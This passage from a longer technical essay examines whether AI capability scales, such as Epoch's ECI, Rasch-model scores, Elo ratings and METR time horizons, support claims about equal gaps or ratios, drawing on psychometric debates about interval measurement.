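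Gaps in distant parts of a long scale are even harder to compare. Suppose we stretch the ECI so that each point counts for twice as much as the point 40 below it. The rise from 140 to 150 is then twice the rise from 100 to 110. But any one benchmark separates models only over a short range of the scale, where the distortion is slight. If we give ARC-AGI a logistic curve on the stretched scale, with the same midpoint and the same steepness at that midpoint, every predicted score changes by less than 2 percentage points. WeirdML covers a wider range of ability, and its predictions change by up to about 5 percentage points. A common curve shape therefore determines the relative size of neighbouring gaps much better than that of gaps far apart. Most of the evidence about gaps far apart comes from benchmarks with a wide spread of difficulty.

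Benchmarks may also not share a shape at all. The ECI is fitted to average scores, and an average over questions needn't follow a logistic curve even if every question does. For example, half of a benchmark's questions might have a difficulty of 0 and half a difficulty of 6, all with a discrimination of 1. As ability rises from −1 to 1, the score rises from 13% to 37%. As ability rises from 2 to 4, the score rises only from 45% to 55%, because the model already gets most of the easy questions right and still can't do most of the hard ones. A logistic curve has no plateau in the middle, so an analyst who fits one will misread the second gain in ability as a small one.

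The same doubt applies to tests for people. Wallmark and colleagues found that a model with flexible increasing curves fitted results from the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test better than a standard model from the logistic family. Some of the improvement may arise because the standard model also assumed that abilities follow a bell curve. Choi compared the logistic model with a model for abilities bounded between 0 and 1 in three simulations, and neither measured ability better. That result is informative because the two models are relabellings of each other only when all items share a slope.

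An analyst who doesn't trust any common shape for the items' curves can use Mokken scaling. It still assumes that a single ability lies behind the answers, but otherwise requires only that no item's curve falls as ability rises. The resulting scale is ordinal, so any increasing transformation of it is admissible.

The requirement that curves never fall is worth keeping. Wallmark and colleagues describe a test with one mathematics item and one reading item. If the curves can rise and fall freely, a single "ability" can reproduce all four combinations of right and wrong answers, but a higher value no longer means that the test-taker is better at anything.

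Even an ordinal scale needs data that connect the models. When all models attempt the same items, we can rank them by the number of correct answers, apart from chance error. When models A and B share no benchmark, as can happen in data as sparse as the ECI's, we can still rank A above B if A beats a third model on one benchmark and that model beats B on another. Without such a chain, their ranking depends entirely on the assumed curves.

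### The dispute over the ECI

The case against Epoch AI's claim starts from a comparison with IQ. Classical IQ test makers rank people by total score and then spread the ranks along a bell curve. The gap from 85 to 100 equals the gap from 130 to 145 because of this procedure, so it makes little sense to ask whether the two gaps are "really" the same amount of intelligence. On this view, the logistic curve plays the same role in the ECI. It determines how far apart the benchmark scores lie, so those distances shouldn't be read as a discovery about AI.

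A better curve would not fully answer the objection. Even if every benchmark followed the same logistic curve exactly, the scale would have equal units only of success at answering benchmark questions. Capability in the wider sense could be any increasing function of that success, so equal gaps on the scale could still be unequal gains in capability.

Even so, the choice among the usual link functions hardly changes the overall picture. Replacing each ECI value with the model's rank discards all information about distances, yet the ranks correlate with the original values at about 0.97. Among the 17 models whose capabilities Ho and colleagues list, the correlation is 0.99. A chart of progress therefore looks much the same with either ranks or ECI values on the vertical axis.

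But this only shows that the models are spread fairly evenly along the scale. Ranks are a poor measure of progress, since a company could raise its next model's rank by releasing ten small upgrades first. Even with a correlation of 0.99, individual gaps can also change a lot. Counted in ranks among those 17 models, the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 is 2.75 times the step from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, down from 4 times.

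This report has no direct reply from Epoch to this objection, but Epoch's published reasoning answers part of it. Ho and colleagues wanted the simplest workable model and don't claim to have found the true curve. They began with the idea that a benchmark score rises roughly in proportion to capability, except where the benchmark is far too hard or far too easy. Smoothing the two corners of that line gives an S-shaped curve. They add that benchmark scores also tend to follow such a curve when plotted against time or training compute.

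The curve predicts scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues report an average R² (the share of variation that the model explains) of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. One exception is GeoBench, a test of locating photographs, on which Gemini models score higher than predicted and several Claude models score lower. A different curve wouldn't remove these errors, because they come from models having different strengths.

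Ho and colleagues also tried the unsmoothed version, in which the score is a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%:

score(m, b) = clip(α_b(C_m − D_b), [0, 1])

| | S-shaped curve | Clipped straight line |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.864 | 0.868 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0098 | 0.0095 |
| AIC (lower is better) | −6490 | −6472 |
| Free parameters | 253 | 253 |

Ho and colleagues conclude that the straight line and the S-shaped curve did similarly well in tenfold cross-validation, in which the analyst repeatedly fits a model to nine tenths of the data and predicts the rest. The straight line has slightly smaller errors, but the S-shaped curve has a better AIC, a measure that weighs fit against the number of parameters. The difference is 18 points, which is large by the usual rules of thumb. However, the AIC for a least-squares fit is normally calculated on the assumption that the errors are independent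 and normally distributed. The errors failed three of the four normality tests that Ho and colleagues ran, and they are probably not independent either, since related models probably share errors on the same benchmark.

This result is reassuring for the ECI's practical uses, since the predictions hardly depend on the curve, but much less so for the claim of equal gaps. Going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark is the same gain as going from 50% to 60% under the straight line, but twice the gain under the logistic curve. The mean squared errors correspond to a typical miss of about 10 percentage points for either curve, which is larger than the 8-point miss that showed the straight lines were wrong in the two-benchmark example. More than a thousand scores could still reveal a consistent pattern of small misses, and question-level results would make a sharper test. So far, the data have not established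 the curve that the claim of equal gaps depends on.

Epoch AI concedes that even if the ECI is linear, other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. Time horizons are a clear example. The formula that Ho and colleagues use to convert capability into time horizons predicts about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 8 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 181 minutes for GPT-5. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is about 39 times the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when measured in minutes, compared with 4 times when measured in capability.

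When Ho and colleagues included older data, they estimated that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.6 times as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Yet they observe that many people found the later jump less impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have dulled its effect, and that the estimates for early models may be unreliable. Either explanation could be right. If "impressive" refers to log-odds on benchmarks, the linearity claim is true by construction wherever the logistic model holds. But if it refers to how people react, the claim needs evidence about reactions, and this evidence counts against it.

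### Checking a claim about gaps

Claims about the order of scores don't depend on this dispute, because they stay true under every increasing transformation of the scores. The same holds for comparisons of medians between groups that each have an odd number of models.

If one gap between scores lies inside another, the outer gap is larger under any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4o (1.77) and o1 (2.28) both lie between GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65), so the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is larger than the step from GPT-4o to o1. The same reasoning applies when one company overtakes another. If a company's old model was worse than its rival's old model and its new model is better than its rival's new one, the company made the larger gain, provided the rival also improved.

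The order of two group averages stays the same under any increasing transformation of the scale if one group stochastically dominates the other. This means that the share of its models above any threshold is at least as large as the other group's, and is larger for at least one threshold. Suppose one company has models with abilities of 3, 6 and 9 and another has models with abilities of 2, 5 and 7. Each of the first company's models has higher ability than the second company's model of the same rank, so the first company's average stays higher under any increasing transformation. If neither group dominates, some increasing transformation can reverse the order of the averages.

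For claims that don't pass these tests, we can ask how unequal the steps on the scale would have to be to overturn them. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, developed this approach for surveys in which people rate something such as their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Their measure of non-linearity is 0 if the steps between neighbouring answers are equal and 1 if a single step takes up the whole scale. They then look for the least non-linear transformation that changes the sign of a result. To compare two groups, they check the share of each group at or below each answer. If the difference between these shares never changes sign, one group dominates the other and no increasing transformation can reverse the result.

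To find out how much non-linearity is plausible, they asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to use sliders to place the answers on a line. After checks and corrections, the average non-linearity was 0.17. They then reanalysed more than 28,000 estimates from 73 published papers on wellbeing. For about 25% of the estimates, some transformation of plausible size reversed the sign. The share rose to about 60% when they allowed any increasing transformation. Relative sizes were more sensitive than signs. The estimated effects of unemployment and income mostly kept their signs, but the ratio between them changed a lot even under mild transformations. A claim that one ECI gap is three times another is more like a claim about that ratio than a claim about a sign.

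For three models on an ability scale, a simpler calculation is enough. Let d₁ be the lower gap and d₂ the upper one. To make them equal, an average unit in the smaller gap must be worth as many times an average unit in the larger gap as the larger gap is times the smaller. If the worth of a unit also changes at a steady rate along the scale, by a factor of exp(c) per unit, the gaps are equal when

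exp(c·d₂) + exp(−c·d₁) = 2

When the gaps differ, this equation has one solution other than c = 0. The last column of the table, calculated from that solution, shows how many times as much a unit must be worth at one end of the three models' range as at the other.

| Claim | Lower and upper gap | Ratio of larger to smaller | Steady change needed to make them equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 was a larger step than GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.21 and 0.84 | 4.0 | 27-fold |
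| GPT-4o to o1 was a larger step than o1 to o3 | 0.51 and 0.23 | 2.2 | 5.4-fold |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 was a larger step than GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 0.61 and 0.99 | 1.6 | 2.7-fold |

Of the three claims, the first is the most robust and the third is the most fragile. Overturning the first or third requires compressing the top of the scale, while overturning the second requires stretching it. Converting capability into time horizons stretches the top enough to overturn the second claim. The predicted horizon rises by 39 minutes from GPT-4o to o1 and by 62 minutes from o1 to o3.

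The same calculation applies to claims about the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. This acceleration would disappear only if a unit above the April 2024 frontier represented about half as much progress as a unit below it.

It is harder to judge how much bending is plausible for an AI index than for a survey, because an index has no respondents who could arrange its points on a line. The best substitute is to refit the whole index with several curves that predict the scores about equally well, and to report how much the ratio of the gaps being compared changes. On the single benchmark with scores of 50%, 73.1% and 88.1%, replacing the logistic curve changed the ratio of the gaps by a factor of up to about 1.5. A change of that size would make the two GPT jumps nearly equal,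 but the gap above Claude 3.5 Sonnet would still be well over twice the gap below it.

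## Whether a Rasch model gives ability equal units

Many psychometricians believe that the Rasch model, in which all items share one discrimination, avoids an arbitrary choice of curve. They hold that a test that fits the model measures ability in equal units, much as a thermometer measures temperature. Critics answer that a good fit can't establish that the units are equal. The dispute matters for AI evaluation even when nobody mentions the Rasch model, because anyone who treats an AI system's accuracy as a complete summary of its answers relies on one of the Rasch model's properties.

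### The total score and the constant gap

Suppose models A and B have abilities of 0 and 1, and items 1 and 2 have difficulties of 0 and 1. The table gives each model's chance of success on each item, first when both items have a discrimination of 1, and then when item 2 has a discrimination of 2.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 2 with discrimination 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| B | 73% | 50% | 50% |
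| Gap in log-odds | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With equal discriminations, A solves only item 1 with a probability of 0.50 × 0.73 and only item 2 with a probability of 0.50 × 0.27. When A solves exactly one item, that item is therefore item 1 in 73% of cases, and the share is the same for B. Knowing which item a model solved doesn't help us tell A from B, so only the total matters. Statisticians call this total a sufficient statistic for ability. The result holds for any two Rasch items, because the odds that the solved item was item 1 are exp(θ − b₁)/exp(θ − b₂) = exp(b₂ − b₁), which doesn't depend on θ.

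Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) also show the converse in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. Suppose the total score is sufficient and a model's answers are independent of one another at a given ability. Swapping a success on one item for a success on another leaves the total unchanged, so the relative odds of the two patterns can't depend on ability. The log-odds of success on the two items must therefore differ by the same amount at every ability, as in the Rasch model. An evaluator who reports accuracy as if it contained all the information that the answers give about ability is assuming that all items discriminate equally.

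The other special property is that the gap in log-odds between two test-takers is the same on every item. B's log-odds exceed A's by 1 on both items because the difficulty b cancels out of (θ_B − b) − (θ_A − b). Georg Rasch, the Danish mathematician who developed the model, called this specific objectivity, meaning that a comparison of two test-takers doesn't depend on which items the examiner uses, and a comparison of two items doesn't depend on who answers them.

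Both properties fail when item 2 has a discrimination of 2. The gap between A and B in log-odds is then 1 on item 1 and 2 on item 2. If a model solves exactly one item, the chance that it was item 1 is 88% for A and 73% for B, so which item was solved now gives information about ability that the total does not. Which item is harder also depends on the model's ability. A model with an ability of 3 would solve item 1 95% of the time and item 2, nominally the harder one, 98% of the time.

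The ratio of two gaps is still the same on every item, so the loss is smaller than it may appear. But both models measure success in log-odds from the start, and a sceptic can question that choice.

### Equal steps from order alone

Units of weight come from combining objects. Two lumps of clay pressed together weigh the sum of their separate weights. Nobody can combine two people's abilities like that. Norman Campbell, an influential member of the British Association committee that debated sensation in the 1930s, considered such combination essential to measurement. In 1964, Duncan Luce and John Tukey answered with additive conjoint measurement, a theory that derives units without combining anything.

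The theory starts from a table of success rates, with test-takers as rows and items as columns, and uses only the order of those rates. Suppose model A succeeds on an easy item exactly as often as model B does on a hard one. B's extra ability then exactly makes up for the extra difficulty. If B succeeds on the easy item as often as a third model, C, does on the hard one, C's advantage over B makes up for the same extra difficulty. The gap from A to B therefore equals the gap from B to C, without any assumption of a logistic curve. Repeating this comparison with more models gives a series of equal steps in ability. The zero and the size of the step can be chosen freely, so the result is an interval scale.

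A Rasch model gives ability equal units only if ability and easiness (difficulty with its sign reversed) combine by addition. *A Multidimensional Model to Facilitate Within Person Comparison of Attributes* (Davison, Chung and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions for this. Single cancellation requires the AI models to fall in the same order on every item, and the items to fall in the same order for every AI model. Double cancellation concerns trade-offs between ability and difficulty. Solvability requires that the AI models and items needed for each equal step exist. The Archimedean condition rules out gaps so large that no finite number of steps could cover them.

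This table shows an example of double cancellation. A, B and C have abilities of 0, 1 and 2. The items have difficulties of 3, 1.5 and 0, and each has a discrimination of 1.

| | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 18% | 50% |
| B | 12% | 38% | 73% |
| C | 27% | 62% | 88% |

A does better on the medium item than B does on the hard one (18% to 12%), so A + medium must exceed B + hard, where the letters stand for abilities and the item names for easiness. B does better on the easy item than C does on the medium one (73% to 62%), so B + easy must exceed C + medium. Adding the two inequalities cancels B and medium, leaving A + easy > C + hard. In the table, A indeed does better on the easy item than C does on the hard one (50% to 27%).

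Now replace the hard item with one that has a difficulty of 1.9 and a discrimination of 2.

| | Hard and steep | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 18% | 50% |
| B | 14% | 38% | 73% |
| C | 55% | 62% | 88% |

The models and the items keep their order, so single cancellation still holds. The two premises of double cancellation also hold (18% is above 14%, and 73% is above 62%). But A's 50% on the easy item is now below C's 55% on the hard one, so double cancellation fails. No increasing transformation of the percentages can turn this table into sums of row and column values. Davison and colleagues cite Brogden's general result from 1977 that success probabilities from a Rasch model satisfy the four conditions and those from a two-parameter model do not.

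A violation doesn't prove that ability lacks equal units, though. The abilities behind the second table are still 0, 1 and 2, and only the unequal discriminations caused the failure.

Passing is also weak evidence when the table is small. Abilities of 0, 0.1 and 1.55, with easiness values of 0, 1.5 and 3, reproduce the order of all nine cells in the first table, but they make the gap between B and C 14.5 times the gap between A and B, instead of equal to it. The order of the cells narrows the ratio of gaps to a small range only when there are many models and items, with closely spaced abilities and difficulties. An evaluator can write more questions but can't obtain a model at every ability level the test needs.

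### Whether a good fit is evidence of equal units

In 1979, Perline, Wright and Wainer argued in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* that the Rasch model puts conjoint measurement theory into practice. The original form of the theory cannot handle the chance errors in real answers. In the Rasch model, the probabilities behind the answers are additive when converted to log-odds, and analysts can test the model's fit statistically.

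Perline and colleagues tested double cancellation on two sets of data. One recorded nine yes-or-no items, such as past drug use, for 490 people released from American prisons. The parole board used these items to predict reoffending. The other set came from Rasch himself and contained the results of an intelligence test taken by 1,094 Danish recruits. Perline and colleagues grouped people by total score, calculated the share of each group that passed each item, and checked every 3-by-3 table they could form. Among tables where the order of rows and columns didn't already guarantee the result, double cancellation failed in 24% for the parole data and 11% for the recruits. An earlier study of loudness had found failure rates of 0.2% to 2.6%. Sampling error alone would cause some failures, but they had no way of calculating how many.

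A computer search for the transformation that made the data most nearly additive gave almost the same scale as the Rasch model, with correlations of 0.997 for the parole data and 0.990 for the recruits. This agreement is poor evidence that the data are additive, because the parole data had the higher correlation even though they violated additivity more often.

The check is also circular. It groups people by total score and treats everyone with the same total as equally able, which Perline and colleagues concede is justified only if the Rasch model holds. They had little choice, because a person can't attempt an item afresh after seeing it. An AI model can if the evaluator restarts it between attempts, so the evaluator can estimate each cell directly. But Truong and Koyejo point out that when the evaluator sets the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero, many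 models give the same answer every time, so each of their cells is either 0% or 100%.

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, objects to inferring from a Rasch model's fit that an attribute has been measured. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), he argues that psychometricians accept that mental attributes are quantities without seriously testing this hypothesis, and hardly notice that it is one. An attribute could have an order without having distances that can be compared.

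In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell (2004) argues in detail that a response model's good fit doesn't show that the attribute is a quantity. In six textbooks, he found poor fit attributed to extra dimensions, unequal discriminations or answers that depend on one another, but never to the possibility that the attribute isn't a quantity. Test makers also remove items that fit badly, so a good final fit is partly a result of that selection. And a model can fit when the attribute has only an order. Michell cites items based on Jean Piaget's stages of child development. The stages come in a sequence but have no distances between them, yet answers to the items fitted the Rasch model.

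Michell's most interesting argument is that the model's units depend on random error. Suppose a model solves an item whenever its ability plus a random error exceeds the item's difficulty. If the errors follow a logistic distribution with spread s, the log-odds of success are (θ − b)/s, where θ is ability and b is difficulty. Take model A with ability 0, model B with ability 1 and an item with difficulty 0.5. Cutting the spread from 1 to 0.1 has the same effect as multiplying every ability and difficulty by 10, so A nearly always fails and B nearly always succeeds. With no error, A always fails and B always succeeds, and this would still be true if B's ability were 100, so the answers show only the order of the abilities and difficulties. Michell concludes that psychometricians derive "what they want most (measures) from what they know least", namely the shape of the error.

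Under the Rasch model, a test reveals less about distances as it becomes more precise, a seemingly odd result that psychometricians call the Rasch paradox. Michell (2014), in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, maintains that the paradox is genuine. Sijtsma and Emons, in *Separating models, ideas, and data to avoid a paradox*, reply that it disappears once we separate the formal model, ideas about how people answer, and the data they produce. Either way, a Rasch unit is a distance relative to the noise, so single gaps are comparable only if the noise is about the same for all the AI models. Changing a model's temperature, for example, could alter the unit without changing the model's ability.

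The strongest reply to Michell comes from Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*. They agree that analysts don't test the hypothesis that an attribute is quantitative in isolation, but together with the assumptions of a single dimension and a particular curve. Analysts often reject the resulting model. Borsboom and Mellenbergh consider joint testing normal science, since no hypothesis in any field is tested alone. They also distinguish conjoint measurement, which constructs a scale to represent observed relations, from item response theory, which proposes an unobserved attribute to explain the answers. Proposing such an attribute makes a stronger claim about the world, but the claim has testable consequences.

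Michell answers that a researcher who already accepts the other assumptions could use cancellation conditions to test separately whether ability is quantitative. Davison and colleagues report that such direct tests haven't settled the matter, because one data set yields many tests and passes only some of them. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) defends the Rasch model but concedes that fitting it doesn't automatically produce a conjoint measurement, while maintaining that it could in principle.

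A more modest position is to treat one unit on the Rasch scale as one unit of log-odds on these items, without claiming that units of ability are equal. This still involves a convention, because the exponential version of the scale fits the answers equally well. We have the same choice with length, since we could record the exponential of the number of rods laid end to end. We prefer the plain count because laying rods end to end then corresponds to addition. With the Rasch scale, the corresponding fact is that extra ability makes up for extra difficulty on the items in the test.

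### Justifying a scale by its use

Some researchers think that a scale needs no such foundation if it serves its purpose. Many purposes don't require equal units. *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* (2024) notes that decisions based on tests are often binary or need only a coarse ordering. For example, a company that deploys a model if its score passes a threshold can use an ordinal scale.

Comparing averages requires stronger assumptions about the scale, which led to a similar dispute in information retrieval, the study of search engines. A common measure is reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. Suppose search engine X's first relevant result is in position 1 for one query and position 5 for another, while Y's is in position 2 for both. X has the higher average reciprocal rank, 0.6 to 0.5. But if every step down the page counts equally, Y is better,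 because its average position is 2 and X's is 3.

In *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), Marco Ferrante, Nicola Ferro and Norbert Fuhr argued that averages need an interval scale, and proposed replacing measures like reciprocal rank with versions whose possible values are equally spaced. Alistair Moffat objected that reciprocal rank is already an interval scale for any users whose experience it matches. Reciprocal rank treats the step from position 2 to position 1 as worth three times the step from position 3 to position 2. If that is how much those users gain, equal spacing would distort the results. On his view, rejecting the measure takes arguments or data about users, and uneven spacing is not enough.

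In *Response to Moffat's Comment*, Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) reply that Moffat misunderstands interval scales, which they say require equally spaced objects in the real world, and that he ignores whether conclusions survive admissible transformations. Moffat seems right that measured values needn't be evenly spaced. Celsius is still an interval scale when three days measure 10, 11 and 30 °C. But his defence works only if someone shows that users value the steps in the proportions the measure assigns, and calling the measure useful doesn't show that.

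If an AI company compares two training projects by ability points gained per dollar, it assumes that each point is worth the same to it. The fit of a Rasch model can't establish this, but evidence about how much the company benefits at different scores could.

### Fitting the Rasch model to AI data

Recent studies mostly find that AI benchmarks violate the assumption of equal discriminations. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested the assumption on eight safety benchmarks, with about 170 models each, and rejected it on all eight with a likelihood-ratio test. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) estimates discriminations from 0.27 to 8.11, so one unit on the latent scale multiplies the odds of the scored outcome by 1.3 on the least discriminating item and by about 3,300 on the most discriminating.

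*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that the two-parameter model fitted better than the Rasch model on all 53 subsets of two benchmarks, the general-knowledge test MMLU and the mathematics test MGSM. This count means little by itself, because the Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model and should never fit better. The size of the improvement is more informative. The geometric mean of the probabilities that the fitted model gave to the observed answers, calculated from the reported fit, rose from 84% to 88% on MMLU and from 65% to 68% on MGSM.

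The two-parameter model's extra parameters don't always improve predictions. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) compared the two models under five estimation methods, and the model with equal discriminations predicted answers more accurately under three of them. With the method the paper proposes, that model was 79.5% accurate and the two-parameter model was 75.6% accurate. The two models can also give similar ability estimates. In the guardrails study, the estimates correlated at 0.977, which is good evidence that the models rank abilities similarly but weaker evidence that they agree on the gaps between them.

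Truong and Koyejo describe two responses to a poor fit. Most item response theorists choose a more flexible model, while the Rasch school discards the items that fit badly because it holds that they don't measure the same thing as the rest. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which validates a university test, states the Rasch position that misfit calls for revising the test rather than the model.

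Discarding items can narrow what a benchmark measures. Suppose a reasoning benchmark has 80 mathematics questions and 20 programming questions, and success at programming is only loosely related to success at mathematics. The total score then mostly reflects mathematics, so the programming questions have shallow curves and fit badly. Removing them may leave a set of questions that fits the Rasch model very well, but an AI model that improves only at programming would not score any higher on it. In *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement*, Linacre and Fisher defend requiring a single dimension by arguing that anyone who speaks of "more" or "less" of something is already treating it as a dimension. This is a fair point about the word "more", but it doesn't show that the dimension left after the deletions is the one the benchmark's users care about.

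A safer use of Rasch expectations is to find questions worth reviewing. Truong, Tu and colleagues flagged questions whose results correlated weakly or negatively with those on other questions, and asked experts to review them. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions had flaws such as wrong answer keys or faulty grading, so deleting every flagged question automatically would have removed some sound ones even in the best case. Passing this check also isn't evidence of equal units, because positive correlations are predicted by any model with a single ability in which the chance of a correct answer rises with that ability, however much the questions differ in discrimination.

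Other researchers keep the items that don't fit the Rasch model and change the statistical model instead. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) places AI models and items on a map and gives each AI model a better chance on items near it, so a weaker AI model can have a better chance than a stronger one on particular items. Lee and Jo (2026), in *Microstate Response Model*, let the chance of a correct answer to an item fall over part of the ability range and require only the score on the whole test to rise with ability. Both approaches preserve more of the benchmark's content but give up the constant gap that distinguishes the Rasch model.

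Even when researchers adopt the Rasch model on principle, the unit may depend on whose responses are used to calibrate it. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments using a hate speech questionnaire developed for human raters under the Rasch model. A scale calibrated on the language models' ratings put the comments in a similar order to one calibrated on human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But the questionnaire items on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the language models' scale. This violates specific objectivity, which requires the gaps between items to be the same whoever responds.

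## Judging ratio claims about win odds, time horizons and bits

The Rasch model's constant gap in log-odds is also a constant ratio of odds, so it supports ratio claims about the odds of success even though the abilities lie on an interval scale at best. People make similar claims when they report that one model has ten times another's odds of winning, can do tasks twice as long, or can solve problems with twice as many bits of difficulty.

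A ratio claim about scores, like one about temperatures, needs a zero that isn't set by convention, but such a zero isn't enough. Suppose models A and B score 3 and 6 on a scale where 0 means no success at anything. Squaring the scores gives 9 and 36, which keeps the zero and the order but turns "twice" into "four times". To choose between the two scales, we have to say what quantity we are multiplying, such as odds, minutes or bits.

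### Win odds

Elo ratings come from chess, and several AI leaderboards use the same mathematics to rank models by how often people prefer one model's answer to another's. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Dividing this by the chance that A loses gives A's odds:

odds = 10^((R_A − R_B)/400)

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 100 points multiplies the odds by 10^(1/4), or about 1.78, so the higher-rated player wins 64% of the time. Doubling the odds takes about 120 points.

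The ratings themselves have no meaningful zero, since adding 1,000 points to all of them changes no prediction. A player rated 2800 has twice the rating of a player rated 1400, who has twice the rating of a player rated 700, but the predicted odds are about 3,200 to 1 for the first pair and 56 to 1 for the second.

We can get a scale with a zero by defining each player's strength as S = 10^(R/400). The prediction becomes

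P(A beats B) = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

This is the Bradley-Terry model, in which A's odds against B are the ratio of their strengths, S_A/S_B. Adding a constant to every rating multiplies every strength by the same factor, so the odds stay the same. A player with a strength of 0 would always lose to anyone with a positive strength. No real player is that weak, but a scale's zero can be meaningful even if nothing reaches it, as with absolute zero on the kelvin scale.

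If strength is defined by win odds, "B has twice A's strength" means that B has twice A's odds of winning against any opponent. If A's odds are 1 to 1 against one opponent and 1 to 4 against another, B's should be 2 to 1 and 1 to 2. Actual results can contradict this definition. If B beats A at odds of 2 to 1 and A beats C at 3 to 1, B should beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. If B beats C only 60% of the time over many games, no set of strengths fits all three results.

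Doubling odds of 9 to 1 raises the chance of winning only from 90% to 95%, so twice the odds doesn't mean twice the probability. The odds also depend on the format of the contest. A player who wins single games at 2 to 1 wins a best-of-seven match 83% of the time, or at odds of 4.8 to 1. Each player's skill is the same in both formats, so neither 2 nor 4.8 can be taken as the ratio of their skill.

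A model with twice the odds of winning isn't necessarily twice as capable. In a programming contest where the first correct solution wins, a model that is always 1% faster than its rival wins every time, so its odds are infinite. The best chess engines no longer lose to people, but few would call them infinitely better at chess. Much of their advantage comes from never making the clear mistakes that decide games between humans.

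The same mathematics applies to a benchmark if we treat each question as an opponent. A model that solves 60% of the questions has odds of 1.5 and one that solves 40% has odds of 0.67, so the first model's odds are 2.25 times the second's. Hernández-Orallo notes that some measurement researchers accept claims of this form, for example that one student's odds of answering a class of items correctly are twice another's. The class of items has to be part of the claim unless all items have the same discrimination, and the ECI's benchmarks differ in discrimination.

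### Time horizons

Time horizons look like a better candidate for ratio claims, because minutes have a non-arbitrary zero. The best-known estimates come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, from multiple-choice questions that take a few seconds to software projects that take a skilled person many hours. They ran each AI agent (a model with its scaffold) about eight times on each task and recorded how often it succeeded.

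They also timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, so "a four-hour task" is one that took about four hours for the people who completed it. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

For each agent they then fitted the curve

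P = σ(β(log h − log t))

where σ is the logistic function, t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β is the slope of its curve. This resembles the two-parameter model, with log h as ability and log t as difficulty. But the difficulties come from a clock and not from the agents' answers, and the slope belongs to the agent instead of the item.

With natural logarithms, the equation gives odds of success of (h/t)^β. For an agent with a horizon h of one hour and a slope β of 1, the odds are 1 to 1 on a one-hour task, 2 to 1 on a half-hour task and 1 to 2 on a two-hour task.

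Switching from minutes to hours divides h and t by 60 and leaves h/t unchanged. The success rates alone don't determine the ratios between horizons. If we squared every h and t and halved every β, all the predictions would stay the same, but a horizon twice as long as another would become four times as long. We can't make this change because t is a measured duration. The ratio scale therefore comes from the human timings, and a ratio of horizons is a ratio of human working times.

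Kwa and colleagues estimate a 50% time horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025). At a 50% success rate, then, o3 can complete tasks 3,300 times as long as GPT-2 can. This doesn't show that o3 is 3,300 times as capable.

### Ratios at different success levels

The choice of 50% is a convention, and other levels give other horizons. Setting the odds (h50/t)^β equal to 4, which is an 80% success rate, and solving for t gives

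h80 = h50 × 4^(−1/β)

If two agents have the same slope, their 80% horizons are in the same ratio as their 50% horizons. If their slopes differ, the two ratios differ, and the agent with the longer 50% horizon can have the shorter 80% horizon. In the table, agent X has a 50% horizon of 100 minutes and a slope of 1, while agent Y has a 50% horizon of 200 minutes and a slope of 0.5.

| Success level | Horizon of X (minutes) | Horizon of Y (minutes) | Y ÷ X |
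|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 3,200 | 8 |
| 50% | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| 67% | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 80% | 25 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 11 | 2.5 | 0.22 |

The two curves cross at tasks of 50 minutes, so X is more reliable on shorter tasks and Y on longer ones. The claim "Y's horizon is twice X's" is true at 50% success but false at 80%, and whether Y is the better agent depends on how long the tasks are.

Such reversals should be uncommon for the agents in the 2025 data. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.77 and 1. With slopes in that range, changing the success level from 50% to 80% changes the ratio of two horizons by a factor of at most 1.5, so two agents can switch order only if their 50% horizons are within that factor of each other.

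The growth rate depended even less on the success level. From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. A claim about the long-run doubling time is therefore safer than a claim about the ratio between two models' horizons.

### Whose minutes they are

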